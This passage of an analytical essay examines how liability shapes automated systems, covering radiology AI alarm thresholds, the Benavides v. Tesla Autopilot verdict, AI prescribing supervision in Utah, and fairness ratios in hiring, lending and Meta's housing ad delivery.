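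Evidence about error rates could weaken this effect. In the example of 100,000 people, 98% of the alarms at the lower threshold are false, and a radiologist's lawyer would want jurors to know that. Bernstein said people had more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they knew it makes mistakes. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to measure how often their software is wrong.

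### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group later tested whether reading a scan without AI first affects how much a radiologist is blamed. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another brain bleed that the radiologist missed and the AI correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read the scan without AI and then again with the AI's result.

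The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. A hospital could therefore reduce its payouts by adopting double reading even if this prevented no injuries. Double reading might also prevent some injuries, since an incorrect AI result can mislead a radiologist who sees it first. An auditor can compare how much disease each routine finds, and check the software's timestamps to see whether radiologists spend time on the first reading or just click through it. Nobody yet knows whether double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the problem (AJMC, 2026).

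In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, recommends using such findings to decide whether a hospital should buy an AI product, change its doctors' workflow or settle a case. If hospitals take that advice, jurors' opinions could affect how hospitals use AI long before a case reaches trial.

### When an ignored alarm becomes evidence

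A patient's lawyer can use an ignored alarm as evidence only if a record of it survives. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, report that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm, which protects them but slows their work.

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI results with radiologists' reports for 650 scans and found that they differed in some way on 546 (84%). Of these disagreements, 340 involved nodules that might need action. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements agreed with the original report in all but two cases. A hospital that stored these results would have hundreds of recorded disagreements, any of which a lawyer could use if that patient later turned out to have cancer, even though the original radiologist was probably right in nearly all of them.

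In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether keeping a record changes what radiologists do. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI but that the researchers had made up, including eight false alarms and four misses. The researchers told them before one of these three sessions that the AI results would not be saved, and before the other two that they would be.

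In the eight false-alarm cases, the radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan 51.4% of the time without AI. The rate was 80.5% when they saw AI results that would not be saved, and 86.0% when they saw the same results and believed the hospital would keep them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with the AI as the legally safe option when its result is on record.

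The result is suggestive at best. Bernstein and colleagues analyzed only five radiologists, and the difference between saved and unsaved results amounts to about two of 40 readings. None of the radiologists faced a real lawsuit, and most of the increase in unnecessary scans occurred even when they believed no record would be kept. Doctors also describe their own behavior differently. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes, reports that most say they would trust their own or a colleague's judgment over a conflicting AI recommendation.

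If stored alarms do create legal risk, a hospital can respond by investigating more of them, raising the threshold to produce fewer, or deleting the records. Deleting the records protects the hospital without helping patients, and destroys the evidence an auditor needs to find out which alarms doctors ignored. The auditor should therefore check when the hospital adopted its storage policy and whether it changed the policy after a claim.

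Frequent false alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which doctors stop paying attention to alarms. This gives a vendor a reason to raise the threshold even if it isn't worried about lawsuits. It also strengthens the hospital's legal reason to raise it, because a radiologist with alarm fatigue is more likely to dismiss a correct alarm and leave a record of doing so.

### Direct evidence is scarce

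Almost no direct public evidence shows that a vendor or hospital has chosen a threshold because of lawsuits. Regulatory summaries that report a system's accuracy can show where its threshold lies, but they seldom give the company's reason for choosing it. The review of doctors' attitudes found only three studies that examined malpractice and four that examined liability.

For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, researchers interviewed 11 Belgian doctors in late 2025. Doctors complained that AI tends to favor catching every cancer over avoiding false alarms. They also said that they remained responsible for decisions even though they didn't control how the software worked. But they didn't attribute the false alarms to fear of lawsuits, and they hadn't set the thresholds themselves.

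Hospitals may have no control over the threshold. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products at their manufacturers' default thresholds, partly because the researchers could not obtain probability scores and adjustable settings for both. An auditor should first find out who can change the threshold. If only the vendor can, a hospital's claims can affect the threshold only indirectly, such as through the hospital's complaints or choice of product.

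### Other reasons for a low threshold

A low threshold may reflect the needs of a screening program. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of AI that detects the eye disease macular degeneration, recommends a lower threshold when the main aim is to avoid missing disease and a higher one when clinics can take few referrals. In direct comparisons, the AI systems missed slightly more disease than human graders but raised fewer false alarms. Fear of being sued for misses would, on its own, produce the opposite pattern. Payment can also matter, since a hospital that charges for each follow-up scan earns money from false alarms.

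Regulators may also require a minimum sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients a system flags. A vendor aiming for 90% with as few false alarms as possible would choose the highest threshold that still reached 90%. An auditor can recognize this by comparing the system's measured sensitivity with the target.

Sometimes a statistical formula sets the threshold. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, researchers chose a cutoff for a breast cancer system using the Youden index, which gives equal weight to sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared). If the system's probabilities are calibrated, this method sets the threshold at the share of patients who have the disease. When 1% of patients have cancer, the threshold is 1%, which implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor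 could mistake that ratio for a fear of lawsuits, although nobody considered the consequences of either error.

The same cutoff can also produce different alarm rates on different machines, so a hospital may get more alarms than its neighbor simply because it owns different equipment. The mammography system flagged 23.5% of cases from Siemens devices but only 5.0% from Philips devices. Routine screening found 16 cancers that the system missed, and 12 of them were on Philips images.

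Raw scores can mislead an auditor as well. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on data with a more even mix of sick and healthy patients than occurs in practice. Suppose half the training scans show cancer, but only 1% of real patients have it, and nobody has corrected the scores. A raw score of 50% then means a real probability of about 1%. The 2% threshold from the earlier example would be about 66% in the software, and the 0.1% threshold about 9%. An auditor has to convert the scores into real probabilities before using the formula backward.

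The result should then be compared with two other ratios, one based on the harm each mistake does to patients and the other on what each mistake costs whoever controls the threshold. If the threshold matches the second ratio but not the first, liability is a plausible explanation. A stronger test compares two diseases that are similar in the harm done by misses and by false alarms but differ greatly in how often patients sue over misses. If the vendor sets a lower threshold for the disease with more lawsuits, and regulation, referral capacity and image quality do not explain the difference, legal cost is the most likely reason.

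## See which human is made to answer

Keeping a person formally in charge of the software can lower a firm's legal costs without any change to a planner or an alarm threshold. When the software makes a mistake, the firm can argue that the driver should have watched the road or that the doctor should have checked the result. Elish (2019) named this arrangement in *Moral Crumple Zones*, which examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system, whether or not anyone planned it that way.

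A supervisor can also prevent injuries, so an auditor has to find out how much control the person really has. Four questions help.

- Can the person see that the software is making an error?
- Do they see it early enough to act?
- Do they have the authority and the means to overrule the software?
- Who pays if they fail to?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no and the person is still held responsible, the supervision protects the firm more than it protects victims.

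### The same error with and without a driver

With driver assistance, the human is still the driver. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Running a stop sign is equally dangerous to other people in either case, but victims will usually blame the driver first if there is one, and can blame only the company behind the system if there isn't.

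The distinction also affects where a maker lets its software run. With driver assistance, the maker can let the software run outside the conditions it can handle, which engineers call its operational design domain, and leave the driver to judge whether the road is suitable. This makes the product more useful to buyers and lets the maker argue after a crash that the driver was at fault.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

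On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists the undisputed facts. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph while the software kept steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

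The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert.

McGee had more control than the nearly powerless operator Elish describes. The intersection was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph, and nothing prevented him from braking. He accepted that driving safely was his job even with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

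The case against Tesla was that its design made it easy for McGee to stop watching the road. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains the two main theories. The first was that the software let drivers switch on Autopilot's steering almost anywhere, even though Tesla told owners in its manual to use it only on highways and limited-access roads. The second was that drivers could easily get around Autopilot's response to inattention. After repeated warnings, Autopilot gave an inattentive driver a "strikeout" and turned itself off, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. On the drive that ended in the crash, he received one strikeout and five audible warnings before the collision.

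The plaintiffs also pointed to Tesla's marketing. In one commercial, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, though he did believe the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings admitted she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people.

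Tesla had usually succeeded in blaming the driver. It had won two earlier trials and settled at least four other cases. But this was the first Autopilot trial in which the victim was a bystander, whose own carelessness could not reduce the award.

### How much of the loss Tesla pays

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers from the verdict that jurors accepted both design theories.

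The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's share was a third of that, $43 million. The other $86 million was McGee's share. He had settled separately for an undisclosed sum, and very few drivers have insurance or savings close to $86 million. Keeping a driver formally responsible can therefore move a loss from the firm to someone who can't pay it, and the victims may never recover much of it.

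U.S. District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, as a fallback, they asked the court to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending as of its latest update on July 9.

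| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | 0% |
| Compensation only | $43 million | 33% |
| Punitive damages cut to three times compensation | $170 million | 132% |
| Verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |

Critics of the award describe the punitive damages as nearly five times the compensation, which is correct if only Tesla's third counts. They are about one and a half times the whole loss. The whole loss is the better measure if the award is meant to make up for similar injuries that never lead to a payment, but Tesla's third makes more sense if the aim is to punish Tesla in proportion to its fault. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

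Tesla does not seem to have expected this result. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla expected a loss to cost $243 million, refusing would have saved money on average only if its chance of losing was below about 25%, ignoring legal fees. If it expected to pay only its share of the compensation, refusing would have saved money even if it was certain to lose. Tesla may also have wanted to avoid encouraging other claims.

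The main argument for reversal is about incentives. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups and an insurers' association argue that the jury faulted Tesla for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot worked, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They warn that such braking could cause crashes by reacting to hazards that aren't there, and that makers who fear verdicts like this one will leave out driver assistance altogether.

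The warning about false braking is reasonable, but the argument is weaker for the other safeguards. Autopilot already distinguished highways from other roads to apply its 45 mph limit, so Tesla could probably have used the same information to keep it off county roads. A longer suspension after each strikeout would have needed no new sensors. Losing driver assistance would cause more deaths only if supervised drivers are safer than unsupervised ones, which the brief largely assumes.

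A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026. If a state passes a similar law, an auditor can compare the attention checks in that state's cars with those in neighboring states before and after the law takes effect.

### Handing over just before a crash

Autopilot's final alert came too late to help. A car going 62 mph covers about 150 feet in 1.65 seconds. The table assumes braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road. Its 170-foot figure is the distance at which the car detected a vehicle ahead, according to a video that jurors saw.

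| Who brakes | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The driver, 1.5 seconds after the alert | 59 mph |
| The software, at the moment of the alert | 14 mph |
| The software, as soon as it detects the vehicle | Stops about 12 feet short |

The last two rows show the best case, because real software needs time to confirm a detection and real brakes need time to build pressure. One of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that the automatic emergency brakes should have worked in this crash. Still, the first row shows that an alert at that point could have done almost nothing for Benavides or Angulo, even if the driver reacted quickly.

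Software may hand over control late because it can no longer interpret the road, which is most likely just before a crash, so a late handover doesn't prove that the firm was trying to avoid blame. An auditor should check whether the car keeps braking after the handover. A system designed to reduce harm would keep slowing the car until the driver took control, while one designed only to return responsibility to the driver could stop braking once it handed over. The auditor can test this in a simulator with a driver who never responds.

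The auditor should also check how the firm counts crashes. This crash would be included if the firm counts every crash in which the software was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, but not if it counts only those in which the software was on at impact.

### Who holds the crash data

A victim who wants to blame the software needs its records, and usually only the maker has them. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the Benavides plaintiffs got them. Moments after the crash, McGee's car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", which recorded what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024 they hired a hacker, who found the snapshot in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, along with confirmation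 that Tesla had received it.

An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been clumsy but had hidden nothing. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

Tesla used the snapshot to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs used it to show that the car had detected people and kept going. Data like this can greatly change expected liability. If a snapshot raised a plaintiff's chance of winning $43 million from 30% to 60%, the maker's expected payment would rise by about $13 million. Losing the data can also be expensive. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably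 affected the verdict significantly.

A Florida state judge was harsher in a separate case. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes an October 2025 order finding that Tesla had willfully or deliberately disregarded orders to hand over test reports. Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of reports and related material in July 2025, 22 months after the first order. The order containing the finding applies Florida's state court rules, and Benavides was in federal court, although Electrek treats the finding as part of that case.

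An auditor should ask what each car records, who can read it, and when the firm deletes it. The hacker said that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not recover the same data from a car today. Tesla may have done this to improve security, but that explanation would be less convincing if it had also made it harder for owners and the police to get the data on request.

### Makers who promise to pay

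Some manufacturers have offered to accept responsibility when their software is driving. In 2015 Volvo won praise for saying it would do so for its self-driving cars. But a Volvo representative told the BBC that the company would pay only if a flaw in the car's design caused the crash. A customer who misused the technology would still be liable, as would another driver who caused the collision. The legal blog Litigation and Trial concluded that Volvo had "agreed to nothing at all", because a maker already has to pay for design defects.

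A promise like this is worth more if it reduces what a victim has to prove. An auditor should check whether the maker pays without proof of a defect, whether it pays people outside the car, and how it defines misuse. If misuse includes failing to respond to a late alert, the driver is still responsible for the crashes that matter most.

### Who insures a car that nobody drives

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in it can take over. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reported in October that Tesla wanted to start selling the car to the public by the end of the year, though it planned to own most of the cars itself. Buyers will have to arrange their own insurance, according to *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026), which is based on an announcement by Roamly, an insurer that will sell them policies.

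The owner of a Cybercab would therefore pay for the risk without being able to change how the car drives. Suppose extra remote monitoring costs Tesla $60 per car each year and prevents $100 of claims. On a car that Tesla owns and insures itself, the monitoring saves Tesla a net $40. On a car it has sold, the owner's insurer saves the $100 and Tesla loses $60. Tesla would gain from monitoring the sold car only if lower premiums helped it sell enough Cybercabs, or if insurers could recover their payments from Tesla. British law relies on this kind of recovery because it has the insurer pay the victim first.

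Tesla's own cars and privately owned ones are the same model, so comparing them is an unusually good test. If Tesla's cars got safety updates sooner, or more help from remote staff, than private cars on the same streets, the difference in who pays would be a likely explanation. An auditor would first need to rule out differences in how owners maintain their cars.

### Why doctors may ignore better advice

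A doctor defends against a malpractice claim mainly by showing that the treatment met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied this standard to AI advice in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. A doctor who follows advice that departs from the standard risks liability if the patient is injured, even if the advice was better on average. Ignoring the advice and giving standard care is much safer legally. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway.

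Suppose the standard treatment injures 50 of every 1,000 patients and the AI's alternative injures 30. Suppose also that the expected liability per injury is $5,000 after standard care, because the patient would probably lose a lawsuit, and $50,000 after an unusual treatment.

| | Injuries | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 50 | $250,000 |
| AI's alternative | 30 | $1,500,000 |

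The alternative prevents 20 injuries but costs six times as much in claims. It would be cheaper for the doctor only if it caused fewer than five injuries. The real difference may be much smaller, since participants in the experiments described earlier judged hypothetical doctors who accepted unusual advice only a little more harshly. The incentive can also reverse once most competent doctors follow a system's advice, because following it then becomes the standard and a doctor who overrules it takes the legal risk.

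The doctor remains responsible either way, so the first three questions matter as much here as they do in a car. A radiologist can check a nodule that the software has marked by looking at the scan. A doctor who receives only a risk score has much less to check. An auditor should also work out how much time the doctor has for each result, which is one minute at 60 approvals an hour.

### Contracts that move the loss

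A court's division of fault may not determine who bears the loss, because the vendor and the hospital can agree on that in advance. In an indemnity, one party promises to cover some of the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the hospital.

| Contract | Vendor bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $600,000 | $400,000 |
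| Hospital indemnifies vendor | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies hospital, up to $100,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |

The patient gets the same amount in each case, so an auditor who reads only the judgment will not notice the difference. The second contract is most worrying when only the vendor can change the alarm threshold, because the hospital then pays for errors it cannot fix. An auditor should compare the indemnity with the list of people who can change the software's settings, and check that the party that promised to pay has the money or insurance to do so.

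### When the physician steps back

A pilot program in Utah that began on October 5, 2026, reduces the supervising physician's role in three stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the program's AI system, from Nolla Health, which can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

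| Patients | What the physician does | Can the physician stop a bad prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterward | No, but can correct it later |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | No, and will never see most of them |

The early stages can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If the physician found no harmful errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, 60 of 10,000 patients would receive harmful prescriptions, and a physician who checked one in 20 prescriptions would see about three of them.

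The fourth question becomes more important as the physician does less. If the physician's malpractice policy had to cover a claim over the 5,000th prescription, the physician would be paying for a decision he or she probably never saw. If Nolla's policy had to cover it, the cost would reach the company that can change the software. An auditor should therefore ask for the malpractice policy at each stage and check that it covers prescriptions no human approved.

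### How well people supervise software

Firms can reply that supervision prevents harm as well as moving liability. That is sometimes true, and both sides in Benavides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The benefit depends on how many of the software's errors people catch. Suppose driver assistance makes ten dangerous errors per million miles. A driver who catches 99% of them will have one crash every 10 million miles, but a driver who relaxes and catches only 90% will have one every million miles. Better software may not fix this, because drivers have less reason to watch a system that rarely fails.

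The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, investigated Tesla's Autopilot and found that its warnings did not adequately keep drivers attentive. Drivers had braked or swerved late, or not at all, in crashes involving every version of Tesla's hardware. This is good evidence that supervision can fail, but it doesn't show how often, because NHTSA studied crashes and not the cases where a driver caught an error in time to prevent one.

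Tesla responded with a recall. Cummings thought the new rules would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. But Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and NHTSA opened a second investigation after 20 more crashes. The recall followed the agency's findings and came before any jury had ruled against Tesla, so it is better evidence of pressure from regulators than from lawsuits, although earlier settlements may have contributed.

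Medical supervisors can fail too. False alarms misled the radiologists in the small chest X-ray experiment, even though they could see the images themselves.

An auditor can measure supervision directly by planting known errors among a doctor's ordinary cases, or in a driving simulator, and counting how many the doctor or driver catches. The errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect a mistake every few minutes watch more closely than they do at work. The auditor should then repeat the test with a safeguard the firm has rejected, such as a longer suspension or a first reading without AI. If the safeguard catches many more errors at little cost, and the firm relies instead on warnings it can later show a jury, legal cost is a plausible reason for its choice. The firm may also have rejected the safeguard because customers dislike being locked out of a feature they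 paid for, so the auditor should look for complaints and sales research from the time of the decision.

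## Check hiring, lending and housing models for legal tests used as targets

American employment discrimination law offers a number that a developer can give a model as a target, whereas courts judge drivers and doctors by standards such as reasonable care, which nobody can reduce to a single number. A hiring model given that target may pass the legal test without treating applicants much better.

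### Disparate impact and the four-fifths guideline

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact is a claim that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) describe the three steps of a disparate-impact case against an employer.

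1. The plaintiff shows that the employer's procedure selects one group much less often than another.
2. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that the business needs it and that it is valid, meaning that it measures something that matters in the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by finding an alternative that would have served the business about as well with a smaller disparity.

For the first step, federal agencies have used a 1978 guideline. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and generally treat a result below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact.

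Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and a model passes 30% of the women and 50% of the men. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.6. The employer can raise it to 0.8 in two ways.

| | Women passed | Men passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 300 | 500 | 0.6 |
| Pass more women | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Pass fewer men | 300 | 375 | 0.8 |

The first change gives 100 more women a chance at the job. The second helps no women and rejects 125 more men, but the ratio is the same.

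*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) warns in its title against confusing the guideline with the law. An employer can justify a ratio of selection rates below 0.8, and a plaintiff can still sue when the ratio is higher. For example, with 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 40% and 50% meet the guideline, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

### How vendors build the ratio into a model

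Raghavan and colleagues studied the websites of 18 companies that sold automated assessments of job applicants in April 2019. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three named the four-fifths guideline. Every company that made concrete claims about removing bias relied on equal outcomes and this guideline. The study is old and covers only what companies chose to publish, so an auditor needs internal documents to learn what a vendor does today.

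Two of the companies, HireVue and pymetrics, described their method in detail. They built a model and compared its results across groups. If they found adverse impact, they removed the features most correlated with the protected characteristic, or gave them less weight, and tested again. They said this could greatly reduce the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

A vendor can also add a penalty to the training loss when the ratio is too low, or train many models and discard those with a ratio below 0.8. An auditor should therefore look for the ratio in both the training code and the code that chooses between models.

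A simpler method would be to rank applicants separately within each group and accept the same percentage of each. The U.S. Employment Service once reported aptitude test scores as rankings within each group, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice. Ranking within groups preserves the order of applicants in each group, while removing features can discard information that helps to rank them. The law may therefore lead vendors to use a less accurate method to reach the same ratio.

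Raghavan and colleagues suggest legal reasons for aiming at the guideline. Employers want to avoid a lawsuit at the first step, and if a vendor has already reduced the disparity, a plaintiff has fewer alternatives to propose at the third. The 1978 guidelines also require employers to validate a procedure only if it has a disparate impact, so an employer with a passing ratio may not have to prove that the assessment works.

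### What a passing ratio leaves out

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and half of each group is qualified. A model passes 50 men, 45 of them qualified, and 40 women, 20 of them qualified. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.8, but a qualified man has a 90% chance of passing and a qualified woman has only a 40% chance. An unqualified woman also has a 40% chance. Raghavan and colleagues recommend checking for this difference in accuracy, which psychologists call differential validity.

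The ratio also leaves out people who never apply. Suppose an advertisement attracts 1,000 men and 100 women, and the model passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women. Then 500 men and 40 women pass, but the ratio is still 0.8.

The guideline covers "any race, sex, or ethnic group". Other laws protect older and disabled workers, so a vendor can meet the guideline and still face a claim over age or disability. Employers rarely record some characteristics, such as sexual orientation, which makes disparities based on them hard to measure.

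Software that ranks applicants has no selection rate until someone chooses a cutoff. A vendor may test a cutoff that passes half the applicants, while a recruiter may read only the first 20 applications. The auditor should calculate the ratio from the applications that recruiters open.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits report selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they share many of these gaps. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports daily penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

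### The search for a less discriminatory credit model

Lending cases have followed similar steps. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) explains that a lender whose model meets a business need can still break the law if an alternative would have a less discriminatory effect. Finding an alternative used to be slow and expensive. With machine learning, a lender can train hundreds of versions of a model with different features and settings, then compare them.

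In this illustrative example, a lender borrows the 0.8 line from employment law.

| Model | Approved loans that default | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 0.72 |
| B | 5.1% | 0.81 |
| C | 5.1% | 0.92 |
| D | 6.5% | 0.97 |

A lender that only wanted to pass the test could stop at B. C is as accurate as B and has a smaller disparity, while D would require the lender to accept more defaults. If the lender had results for C and still chose B, it was probably trying only to pass the test. An auditor should therefore ask for the rejected models as well as the one in use. A lender has a legal reason not to keep rejected models, or not to search for alternatives at all, because a plaintiff could use C as the less discriminatory alternative.

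Better data can improve a model's decisions. People with little credit history often get poor scores because lenders know little about them, and other data may show that some of them would repay a loan. Outsiders can also examine a model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) cites four reports by an independent monitor of the lending model used by Upstart, an online lender.

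### Meta's housing ads

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the U.S. Justice Department over discrimination in housing advertising. It agreed to build an algorithm, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain how the VRS works and test it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*.

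The settlement defines variance as

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

Each share is a percentage of impressions, with one impression counted each time someone sees an ad. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%.

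Meta runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and normally bids on the advertiser's behalf. VRS measures the variance after the ad starts running, then raises or lowers the bids to reduce it. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance by sex must be 10% or less for 91.7% of ads, and the variance by estimated race must be 10% or less for 81%. An outside reviewer checks the calculations, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the data.

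Meta's paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that VRS reduced variance in simulations and live tests. Imana and colleagues checked this independently by running 36 pairs of identical ads. They declared one ad in each pair as housing, which switched VRS on. The ads were for other things, such as golf, hair products and college courses, because Meta may reject a real housing ad that is not declared as one.

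In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without VRS. Across all pairs, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached.

Imana and colleagues could not see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average results of the ads with VRS. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, so they also made a comparison that depends less on that estimate, running the same hair-product ad under each label with three audiences.

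| How they declared the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Housing, where the settlement required VRS | 43–44% |
| Jobs or credit, where VRS was voluntary | 55–60% |

VRS had a much larger effect where Meta had a legal duty to meet a numerical target. This is good evidence that the settlement shaped the system, although it comes from only one ad. It is weaker evidence that liability in general has this effect, because people can also sue over job and credit ads. Meta may also have had less time to adjust VRS for those categories.

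The settlement's measure also has gaps. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Large and small ads count equally toward the targets. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of impressions. The settlement allows this, though they did not find that Meta does it.

The settlement also doesn't stop Meta from reducing a disparity by showing an ad to fewer people. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad with VRS. Imana and colleagues then tried splitting each ad's budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost, so Meta could have reduced the disparity without raising advertisers' costs as much.

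### What the SafeRent lawsuit changed

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* explains that the score relied heavily on credit and eviction history but ignored housing vouchers, which guarantee that a public agency pays most of the rent. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which represented the plaintiffs, said a landlord rejected Mary Louis because of her score, although her voucher would have covered nearly 70% of the rent.

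SafeRent argued that it wasn't responsible because landlords made the final decision. The Justice Department supported the plaintiffs on this point, and the judge let the main claims proceed, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024.

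The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also changed the product for five years.

- SafeRent's "affordable" model no longer gives landlords a score or a recommendation.
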